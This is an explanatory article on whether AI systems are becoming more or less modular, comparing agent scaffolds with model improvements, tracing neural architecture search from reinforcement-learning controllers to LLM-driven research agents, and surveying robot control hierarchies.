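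On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, the team of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, but a rise from 40% to 76%, for example, would fit. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

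Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to using more tokens. Agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams of agents about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fairer comparison would give a single agent as many tokens as the team, perhaps by letting it work for longer and summarise its notes. The single agent would still be slower, since running sub-agents and their searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

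Anthropic found that performance improved more when it switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than when it doubled the number of tokens Sonnet 3.7 could use.

Forecasting tournaments allow a rougher comparison between scaffolds and better models. The platform Metaculus runs contests in which bots predict real events, and it enters plain bots, with very little scaffolding, as a baseline. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat their plain equivalents by 5 to 11 points per question. The best plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so good scaffolding was worth roughly

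5 / 0.9 ≈ 6 months to 11 / 0.9 ≈ 12 months

of progress in models, or about nine months in the middle of the range. Winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86% of the winners combined several forecasts.

Nine months is probably too high an estimate for a typical scaffold, because the five best bots in a contest got there partly by luck. In earlier rounds, when many entrants still used older models, simple bots with the newest models could finish in the top five. The lead also disappears after about nine months unless the scaffold works equally well with newer models.

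Forecasting is one of the few tasks where combining different networks has a clear purpose. Two models from different companies are less likely to make the same mistake than two runs of one model, so the average of their forecasts tends to be more accurate. One experimental design combined three companies' models with a fourth that its developers had trained further for forecasting.

### The same model in different scaffolds

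The cleanest way to measure a scaffold's effect is to keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. Several tests in 2026 did this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups that the benchmark's organisers use. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted one, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. The scores differ enormously:

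| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

All the standard scores except GPT‑6 Astra's come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the setup but also lists the adapted scores for the other three.

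Faisal concludes that the software around an agent can change its score as much as the model itself. That is true here, but the better system is no more modular, because both setups have one network and the adapter adds no specialised part. The standard setup discards the model's reasoning after each action and passes on only a set of notes, much as a voice pipeline discards the speaker's tone and passes on only a transcript. The adapter lets more information through. The 30-point gap is therefore better evidence that a narrow interface can hurt performance than that adding interfaces helps.

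The adapted setup was also cheaper. GPT‑6 Astra scored 99.9% on it for about $18,800, and 62.7% on the standard setup for about $26,100. On the games it solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Anthropic's team of agents had used extra tokens to get its improvement, but here the model saved tokens because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

Earlier tests on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a weaker model, show what a more elaborate scaffold can add. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, against an official score of 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold rise. OpenAI's "tripled" fits better with the 13.3% the model had scored on the benchmark's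 public games.

In the same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing its weights (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and then use it to plan. If the program predicts that a block will move left and the block moves right, the model has to revise the rules.

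The 95.4% score is somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues reran the model at a higher reasoning setting on any game where it scored below 80%, and kept the better result. They also tested it on public games, which developers can study while they build a scaffold. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet told OpenAI's critics and supporters that general settings open to every customer are fair, but scaffolds made for the benchmark are not. Schema at least comes close to being made for the benchmark. Even so, rerunning some games is unlikely to explain most of the 82-point gap.

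### When a simple scaffold is enough

Elaborate scaffolds have often added little on coding benchmarks. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, is about 100 lines of Python, and its one tool is a command line. Yet it has scored about as well as much more complicated agents on SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from open-source software projects. The command line probably explains much of this, since an agent can use it to search files, edit them and run tests without a separate tool for each job. The agent counts as 1 network and 1 interface, although that interface gives it access to hundreds of existing programs.

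In 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against building teams of agents. Its main objection was that agents working separately can't see each other's decisions. One might store dates as text while another writes code that expects numbers, and each part would look fine by itself. Cognition preferred a single agent that keeps track of everything it has done.

Anthropic's view at the time was closer to this than it sounds. It said that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating. In its own system, the lead agent couldn't redirect sub-agents while they worked, and the sub-agents couldn't consult each other. This matters little when ten sub-agents each look up the directors of different companies, because no answer depends on another, but it is a serious problem when they are all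 changing the same program.

Both companies were describing models from 2025, which were much weaker than today's. Better models may coordinate better, but they can also do more of a job in a single run, so it isn't obvious whether teams or single agents have gained more.

### What training absorbs from scaffolds

Models now do several things that once required scaffolds. In 2022, developers found that models answered hard questions better when a prompt told them to work step by step. By 2024, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answered, and the instruction became mostly unnecessary. ARC Prize (2025) dates the arrival of "AI reasoning systems" to 2024 and names "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate answer, as the theme of 2025. So developers kept building new procedures around models while training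 replaced older ones.

Search followed a similar course. Many early systems fetched the passages most similar to the user's question, added them to the prompt and had the model answer once. Models such as o3, which learned to use tools in training, made that fixed sequence unnecessary. They still use a search engine through the same kind of interface, because training can teach a model when to search but can't give it the contents of web pages published later.

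A model can also learn to manage a team of agents through training. For the agent swarm in its Kimi models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train the coordinator, which splits up a task and gives the pieces to sub-agents. The coordinator learned from results some of what Anthropic's engineers had written into a prompt, such as how many sub-agents to start. People then have less to design, but the interface count doesn't fall, and it may rise if a coordinator that has learned to manage sub-agents well starts more of them.

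Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a scaffold can lose its advantage quickly. In September 2026, less than two months after Schema, GPT‑6 Astra scored 99.9% with only the general settings of the adapted setup, so a special scaffold could have added almost nothing to its score. ARC Prize found that the model's notes described each game in its own compact notation, including the positions of objects, how they interacted and the order of the actions it planned. Schema had required GPT‑5.6 Sol to do something similar. The comparison isn't exact, because Zeng and colleagues used the public games and ARC Prize used a partly private set. GPT‑6 Astra may also have improved through general training rather than anything aimed at such games.

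When ARC Prize gave GPT‑6 Astra a place to run code, the model built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. The finished system had many parts with separate jobs, but its designers had specified only the connection to the code sandbox. The interface count includes only connections that designers specify, so it is 1 here. If models build more of their own software, this count will increasingly understate how modular a system is while it runs.

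Model developers also build scaffolds, which makes it harder to tell whether an improvement came from the model or the scaffold. *GPT-6 Astra* announced both the new model and an update to the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The new model and updated scaffold together completed tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT‑5.6 Sol did in the existing product. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to time both models in both versions of the scaffold.

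## Has the automated search for neural network designs become more or less modular?

Neural architecture search is the automated search for a network's design, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The search system can have many parts whether or not the networks it finds do. Developers train each network described here as a whole, with no designed interface inside it, so each counts as 1 network and 0 interfaces, however complicated its layout.

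The search systems have changed far more. Between 2016 and 2018 they shrank from two networks to one. Since 2025, developers have built the best-known ones around language models, and some now have dozens of interfaces.

A search may train thousands of candidate networks, and counting each one would mostly measure how long the search ran, so all the candidates in a search count as one network here. The counts exclude any later training of the winning design.

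### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to design another. The first network, the controller, output a design as a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. Ordinary software then built the second network and trained it to label CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The second network's accuracy on images held back from training determined the controller's reward.

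Gradients can't pass from the accuracy back to the controller, because a layer has either 36 filters or 48 and nothing in between. Zoph and Le therefore used reinforcement learning. Each update moved the controller's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log P(design),

where P(design) is the probability that the controller gave to the design, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the controller's weights, R is the reward and b is a running average of earlier results. If b is 0.80 and a new design earns 0.86, the update makes its choices more likely. If the design earns 0.74, the update makes them less likely.

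The controller got only one number from each training run, so it needed many runs. It tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says the search took two weeks, which comes to about 11,200 GPU-days. The best design mislabelled 3.65% of test images, slightly fewer than the best earlier network of a similar type. A different hand-designed network in the same comparison had a lower error rate, 3.46%.

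Most of this computing went into weights that the system used once and threw away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which avoided this waste by treating every candidate as a route through one large network. If two candidates both use a certain filter between the same two layers, they share its weights, so training one candidate also partly trains the other. ENAS alternated between training the shared weights and training the controller. It finished in under 16 hours on a single GPU, using more than 1,000 times less computing than the earlier method. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 2.89%, against 2.65% for NASNet, which used much more computing. ENAS still had a controller and a candidate network, with a designed list of choices passing between them.

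### DARTS puts every candidate into one network

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. Where a designer would choose one operation for a connection, DARTS runs all the candidate operations and mixes their outputs:

ō(x) = Σ pₒ · o(x), pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′)

Here o(x) is the output of one operation, αₒ is an adjustable number that measures how strongly the network favours it, and the shares pₒ add up to 1. A small change in α now makes a small change in the output, so gradient descent can train the design along with the weights. The two have separate jobs, which gives a problem with two levels:

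min over α of L_val(w\*(α), α), where w\*(α) = argmin over w of L_train(w, α)

The inner level finds the weights w that give the lowest loss on the training data for a given design. The outer level finds the design whose trained weights give the lowest loss on separate validation data. Solving the inner level for each design would require fully training a network, so DARTS alternates between one small step on α and one on w.

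Suppose a connection has two candidate operations, a filter that multiplies its input by w and a skip connection that passes the input on unchanged. The correct output is three times the input, so only the filter can learn the task. Both α values start at 0, which gives each operation a share of one half, and w starts at 2. For an input of 1, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the squared error is (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25.

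In the design step, raising the filter's α increases the output at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.25. The slope of the validation loss is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 0.25 = −0.75 for the filter's α and +0.75 for the skip connection's. A step size of 0.4 changes the α values to 0.3 and −0.3, which raises the filter's share to about 65%. In the weight step, the same calculation for w on a training example gives a slope of about −1.75, so a step size of 0.1 raises w from 2 to about 2.17.

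This is the simpler version of DARTS. The full version adjusts α using an estimate of what w would be after one more training step. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the strongest operations, discards the rest along with all the trained weights, and trains the resulting design from scratch.

The simpler version of DARTS took 1.5 GPU-days and reached an average error of 3.00%, while the full version took 4 GPU-days and reached 2.76%. Two earlier searches had taken 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days, and reached errors of 2.65% and 2.55%. DARTS was nearly as accurate and used hundreds of times less computing time, though its figures leave out about a GPU-day spent choosing among the results of several runs.

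DARTS is the closest that architecture search came to end-to-end training, but one experiment suggests a limit. When Liu, Simonyan and Yang trained the design and the weights at the same time on all the data, the error rose to 3.56%, worse than the 3.29% they got from picking designs at random. They suspected that the design had overfitted, fitting the training examples too closely. The method depended on a human decision to keep separate data for choosing the design.

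### Random search was hard to beat

The random search in the DARTS paper tried only 24 image designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer chance. One version trained more than 700 random designs briefly, and repeatedly gave the best quarter four times as much training. Another used random designs to train a set of shared weights, then used those weights to choose among thousands of others. The results on CIFAR-10 were close:

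| Method | Average error | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |

DARTS still came first, and its lead is a little larger than it appears in the table, because random search with shared weights averaged 2.92% over six runs. On a language task, random search's best run beat DARTS, but its second run did worse. Most of the benefit evidently came from the shared weights and the list of operations people had chosen, and only a little came from DARTS's search method.

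Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced search methods and found that none included enough information to reproduce its results exactly. Their rerun of DARTS showed that short tests can be unreliable. Of four designs it produced, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the training data had the highest after 600.

Shared weights made the ranking problem worse. *SGAS* (2019) compared DARTS's ranking of designs during the search with their ranking after full training, using Kendall's τ:

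τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The simpler version of DARTS scored 0.16, meaning it put about 58% of pairs in the right order. The full version scored −0.29, with a little over a third of pairs in the right order, which is worse than chance. Yet the full version found the more accurate design in the original paper, so a search can find a good design even if it ranks most designs badly.

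Other search spaces gave better rankings. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) found a correlation of 0.52 between shared-weight accuracy and final performance on one benchmark, but low correlations on two others. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) found that weight sharing clearly beat random search where the correlation was above 0.4. It also found that shared weights favour large networks, so a search can seem to work when it has mainly learned to pick large ones.

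DARTS also tended to favor skip connections too heavily. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) identified 12 benchmarks on which standard DARTS produced poor designs. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed that skip connections can easily recover from a weak start and become dominant, and suggested that this causes the failures. In the two-operation example, the skip connection gains an unfair advantage if w starts at 0.2 instead of 2. The untrained filter is then worse than the skip connection, so the first design step reduces the filter's share. A smaller share also shrinks the filter's gradient, so it learns more slowly, even though it would solve the task perfectly once w reached 3.

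Chu and colleagues added a skip connection outside the competition, so the one inside no longer got credit for helping the whole network train. Researchers have kept repairing DARTS in this way, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) cites more than a dozen variants. But none of these repairs lets DARTS choose an operation that people didn't put into the network beforehand.

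### AlphaEvolve searches through programs

A language model can write an operation that nobody listed in advance. The design is then program text, which can't be improved using gradients, so developers went back to proposing a candidate, testing it and using the score to guide the next proposal.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that does this for computer programs in general. A network design is one kind of program it can improve, but AlphaEvolve isn't mainly an architecture-search system. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new program. The system then repeats a loop:

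1. Software picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Gemini language models write changes to one of the programs.
3. The software applies the changes, and the evaluator runs and scores the result.
4. The best programs that work correctly go into the database.

AlphaEvolve's database can keep several groups of programs that develop mostly separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. It does part of the job of Zoph and Le's controller, which stored what it had learned in its weights, but it records what worked as programs that people can read.

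*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists the system's uses, which include scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits for AI chips and making language models more efficient to train. Google has offered it to all cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

People still do much of the work, mostly on the interfaces, which define what the search can try and how its results are scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. People have to give AlphaEvolve an evaluator that a bad program can't satisfy, rather than the good list of operations that DARTS needed.

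### ASI-Arch divides the research into roles

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to network design in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention. In a standard language model, every word can draw on every earlier word, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, which requires less computation but may lose details.

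ASI-Arch splits the job among three roles. The Researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others as examples, and relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 human-written papers. It proposes a new idea and writes the code for it. Separate checks reject repeated ideas and obviously faulty code. The Engineer trains the network, passes any crash to a debugging agent, and stops runs that are far too slow or suspiciously accurate. The Analyzer compares the result with similar designs and records lessons for later attempts. OpenAI's o3 and GPT‑4.1 did most of this work.

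The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. In 1,350 of them, the network beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these networks at 340 million weights and called 105 state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. Across 14 tests, the best of the five averaged 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 points above DeltaNet. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 833 GPU-days.

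The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research. The results don't support that claim, and the revised version dropped it. Three-quarters of candidates beat DeltaNet in the small tests, so it was an easy baseline to beat. On six tests not used in the search, the five finalists gained only 0.29 points on average, and one scored below Mamba2 overall.

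The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Because every network was trained on the same amount of text, the slower ones got more computing time. Giving each network the same computing time would have been fairer.

The scores of the top 50 designs kept improving, which suggests that the search was learning. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, but this is weaker evidence, because a search that learned nothing would show the same pattern if a constant share of its attempts met a fixed threshold.

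There is also some evidence that the division into roles helped. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. ASI-Arch's best design lowered the training loss by 6.4%, and OpenEvolve's by 0.9%. But OpenEvolve is a general tool without ASI-Arch's notes or specialised checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the roles. The notes probably mattered a lot, since a language model that classified the ideas behind the designs traced about half of them to human papers and only 10% to original thinking.

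*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. For network design, it reports the same totals of 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so this looks like the same search.

### One coding agent or a team of sixteen

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed that a single coding agent could do useful work without all these roles. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that sped up its training. Together, the changes made a larger model train 11% faster.

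Karpathy called the system autoresearch, and *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a benchmark based on it. The agent edits one training file, runs it for 300 seconds and checks the resulting loss. It can change nearly everything except the data preparation and the evaluator, including the network's shape, the learning rate and the batch size. This search is much wider than those in ENAS and DARTS, which choose from lists of layer operations, but it can miss changes that help only in longer runs.

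This loop has the same structure as Zoph and Le's. One network proposes a design, another trains, and the result guides the next proposal. The main difference is that the coding agent starts with extensive knowledge of neural networks, so it can make sensible changes from the first attempt. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) is even closer to Zoph and Le's loop because it uses the results to train the language model that edits the code.

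Other developers have added roles. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) splits the work between specialists and reports improvements to all three of its starting recipes, with no human choosing experiments during the search. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) uses a cheaper Claude model to write training scripts and a stronger one to repair them before they run. The stronger model also suggests a new direction when progress stalls. The work is split this way because a bad decision can waste hours on several GPUs.

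Developers disagree about whether to separate design from coding. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a separate coding agent, which is instructed to fix bugs but leave the design alone. Xu and colleagues had one role write both the idea and the code, because a programmer who sees only a description may not build what the designer meant. As coding agents improve, both that risk and the benefit of having a specialist should shrink.

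The most elaborate published system of 2026 is a team of 16 AI agents that act as researchers. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran every role on one model, GPT‑6 Astra, and gave each researcher a background in a different field, such as dynamical systems or adaptive filtering. Each researcher keeps private notes and can read a shared record of everyone's results. Two reviewers assess each proposal before another agent implements it.

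Only one researcher at a time gets to propose an experiment. A hand-written formula scores researcher *i* as

Aᵢ = r̄ᵢ + c √(log N / Nᵢ),

where r̄ᵢ is the researcher's average reward, Nᵢ is the number of turns it has had, N is the total for the team, and *c* controls how much the team explores. Older turns count for less. After 32 turns, a researcher that has had one turn gets a bonus of about 1.9*c*, while one that has had four gets half as much. The researcher with the highest score goes next.

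The team trained and tested 63 designs in 80 turns. The best one, which adds a second memory to an existing linear-attention network, combined work from several researchers. One introduced the extra memory and another adjusted the size of its updates. A third changed the order in which the two memories learned, which made reasoning and retrieval worse. A fourth used that failure to find a better order.

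At 1.3 billion weights, this design had the best average of four networks in every category. Its leads over the next best were small, at 54.5% against 53.9% on common-sense questions and 67.3% against 66.9% on finding facts planted in long texts. The four networks had equal computing budgets, unlike ASI-Arch's finalists, so the gains didn't come from extra training.

Liu, An and colleagues also removed parts of the team's organisation. On a score where the starting network gets 0, the full team reached 1.04. It reached 0.76 when the researchers took turns in a fixed order, 0.56 without private notes and 0.54 without different backgrounds. Each version was searched only once, and Li and Talwalkar's repeated runs showed how much luck can affect a search, so even differences this large may be partly luck. No version gave all 80 turns to a single agent, so it remains unclear whether the team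 did better than one good researcher would have.

### The counts from 2016 to 2026

The count for AlphaEvolve assumes it is searching for a network design. ASI-Arch's four networks are o3, GPT‑4.1, a model that compares the meanings of texts, and the candidate network. Of its nine interfaces, five connect the Researcher to two checkers, two stores of knowledge and the Engineer. Three connect the Engineer to a debugger, a judge and the Analyzer, and one connects the Analyzer to the record of past results. The minimum for the team of 16 includes each researcher's links to its notes, the shared record and the first reviewer. AI companies may use quite different systems internally.

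By these counts, the newest systems need about as many networks as Zoph and Le's did. The number of interfaces has grown, but only in the systems that divide the work into roles.

| Search system | Date | Network count | Interface count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | November 2016 | 2 | 1 |
| ENAS | February 2018 | 2 | 1 |
| DARTS | June 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| Random search with shared weights | February 2019 | 1 | 1 |
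| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| ASI-Arch | July 2025 | At least 4 | At least 9 |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | March 2026 | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Three agents on two Claude models | September 2026 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
| Team of 16 AI researchers | October 2026 | 2 | At least 48 |

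## Are general-purpose robots moving to a single network?

General-purpose robots have largely moved to a single network for turning camera images into movements. But most leading systems of 2026 put a separate reasoning model above that network, and humanoid robots often have a faster controller below it. As in GPT‑Live, the work is divided mostly by how quickly each part must respond. A robot can take a second or more to decide which dish to wash next, but it has only a few hundredths of a second to react if the dish slips.

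### The classical chain

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug. In the traditional design, perception software finds the mug in the camera image. State estimation combines the mug's location in the image with readings from the robot's joints to estimate where the mug and the arm are. A planner looks for a path that brings the hand to the handle without hitting the table, and a controller works out how hard each motor should push to keep the arm on that path.

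For a single joint, a simple controller calculates

τ = k(q\* − q) − d·v,

where τ is the torque (turning force), q\* is the planned angle, q is the actual angle, v is the speed at which the joint is turning, and engineers choose k and d. With k at 50 and d at 2, a joint that is 0.1 radians short of its target and closing at 0.5 radians per second gets 50 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = 4 newton-metres. The second term acts as a brake, so the arm doesn't overshoot. The controller repeats this sum hundreds or thousands of times a second.

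As in any pipeline, early errors carry forward. If state estimation places the mug a centimetre too far left and the fingers have only half a centimetre of clearance, the robot will miss the handle even with a perfect planner and controller.

The chain has three interfaces, and no networks unless the perception software uses one. In these counts, the small controller inside each motor belongs to the robot's body, much as a loudspeaker belongs to a voice assistant's hardware, but software that coordinates several joints counts as a part.

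### Two early learned systems

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) asked whether a robot does better when perception and control are trained together. Their network had only 92,000 weights and turned camera images directly into motor torques. To train it, they first used the object's true location to find a simple controller for each of several starting positions. The network then learned to imitate those controllers from images alone, so it had a correct action to copy at every moment.

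One task was to fit a block into a shape-sorting cube. From positions used in training, the jointly trained network succeeded in 96% of attempts. A more conventional version, in which the vision layers learned to locate the target and passed that location to a separately trained controller, never succeeded. A third version kept those vision layers unchanged but let the controller learn from their internal features, and it succeeded in 70% of attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the controller more than the target's location, and the rest from training the vision layers and controller together. Voice assistants showed the same pattern, with much of the loss coming from passing on only a transcript.

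Each of these networks learned one task in one place, though, and OpenAI got good results from using two separate networks. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes OpenAI's Dactyl, a robot hand that turned a block to match a target orientation. One network estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. The other used that estimate and the fingertip positions from a motion-tracking system to move the fingers.

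Dactyl managed a median of 13 successful turns in a row with motion-tracking markers on the block, and 11.5 with the camera network. A few numbers describe a rigid block almost completely, so the narrow interface lost little. It also saved a great deal of computing, because the control network learned from roughly 100 years of simulated experience and OpenAI didn't have to render camera images for any of it.

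### SayCan picks from a list of skills

Neither system could follow an unfamiliar instruction. Large language models could help with that, but a language model has no idea whether there is a sponge in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google dealt with this in SayCan, which they described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). Their robot had 551 skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". SayCan chose the skill with the highest value of

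P(skill text | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | skill, current situation).

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's wording as the next step. The second comes from a value function, a network that learned from practice how likely each skill is to work from where the robot is now.

Take the instruction "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and suppose the robot can't yet see a sponge. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

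| Skill | Useful? | Feasible? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Using the language model's score alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge before finding one. The product of the two scores is highest for "find a sponge". SayCan then adds that step to the language model's prompt and scores every option again. With a sponge now in view, "pick up the sponge" scores highest. The robot continues this way until "done" has the highest score.

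In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions and successfully carried out 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The robot completed about 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one, so the new surroundings hurt its skills much more than its planning. Without the value function, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%.

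*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) says that people can read the decisions these systems make, but that the systems depend on predefined skills and interfaces. For example, SayCan can't wipe a table unless someone has given it a wiping skill, however good its language model is.

### RT-2 writes movements as words

A year later, Google DeepMind stopped using the list. Its RT‑2 (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The developers started with a model that could already answer questions about pictures and trained it to output movements in the same way it output words.

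Each movement is a string of eight whole numbers. Six give the change in the hand's position and rotation, one sets the gripper and one indicates whether to stop. The developers divided each continuous range into 256 steps. If the range for sideways movement were 5 centimetres either way, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres, and a move of 2 centimetres to the right would be step 179. The model outputs "179", and ordinary software converts it back into a distance.

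RT‑2 is a single network that learns from both robot recordings and web pages. A picture of a dinosaur from the web and a recording of an arm lifting a toy car train the same weights, so the robot may be able to pick up a toy dinosaur even if no robot recording includes one. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT‑2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT‑1, which had learned mainly from robot data. On tests that required simple reasoning or understanding symbols, such as moving a can to the right picture, RT‑2 did more than three times as well as RT‑1.

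With web training, a version of RT‑2 with 5 billion weights averaged 44% success in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 9% for the same network trained from scratch on robot data. However, RT‑2 didn't learn any new movements from the web. It could apply "pick up" to a new object, but it couldn't fold a towel if its robot data had no folding.

It was also slow. The largest version had 55 billion weights, ran in a data centre and produced one to three movements a second. That is fast enough to lift a can off a table but much too slow to keep a humanoid upright.

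### Two speeds, two levels

Developers responded in 2025 by splitting the work by speed. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives the general form. An upper policy looks at the task *l* and the current observation *o* and chooses an intermediate goal *g*. A lower policy then chooses the action *a* from *g* and *o*:

g ~ π_high(g | o, l), a ~ π_low(a | o, g)

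In SayCan, *g* was an item from a fixed list, but in the newer systems it can be any sentence or a list of numbers that has no meaning to people.

| System | What passes down | Joint training | Upper level's speed | Lower level's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot (February 2025) | A short written command | No | About once a second, or when the user speaks | Up to 50 actions a second |
| Helix (February 2025) | One learned list of numbers | Yes | 7–9 times a second | 200 actions a second |
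| GR00T N1 (March 2025) | Learned lists of numbers | Yes, apart from the language layers | 10 times a second | 120 actions a second |
| π0.5 (April 2025) | A short written command | One model does both jobs | Less often than the lower level | 50 actions a second |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (September 2025) | Written instructions | Two separate models | No published figure | About 50 actions a second in the first Gemini Robotics |

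Hi Robot and π0.5, both from the start-up Physical Intelligence, first write a command such as "pick up the plate" and then produce the movement from it. Hi Robot uses a separately trained model for each step. π0.5 uses the same model for both, with a smaller set of layers for the fine motion. By the counting rules, Hi Robot has two networks and π0.5 has one, but both have an interface between the two steps.

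Figure's *Helix* describes the clearest case of joint training. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, connected a vision-language model with 7 billion weights to a motion network with 80 million. The large model condenses its visual input and the user's request into a single list of numbers. The small network uses the latest list along with its own camera input, and issues about 25 movements for each new list. Gradients pass from the small network back into the large one, so training determines what the numbers represent. During training, Figure also delayed the large model's input to match its lag on the real robot, so that the small network learned to work with slightly outdated lists.

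Figure also says the split lets its engineers work on each half separately. That seems only partly right, because they would need to retrain the small network if they swapped in a different large model.

Google DeepMind expanded the upper level's role further in Gemini Robotics 1.5. That level, a reasoning model named Gemini Robotics‑ER 1.5, can search the web before it plans. If asked to sort rubbish by the local rules, it can find the rules, look at the objects on the table, and send the vision-language-action model one instruction at a time.

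### When joint training does harm

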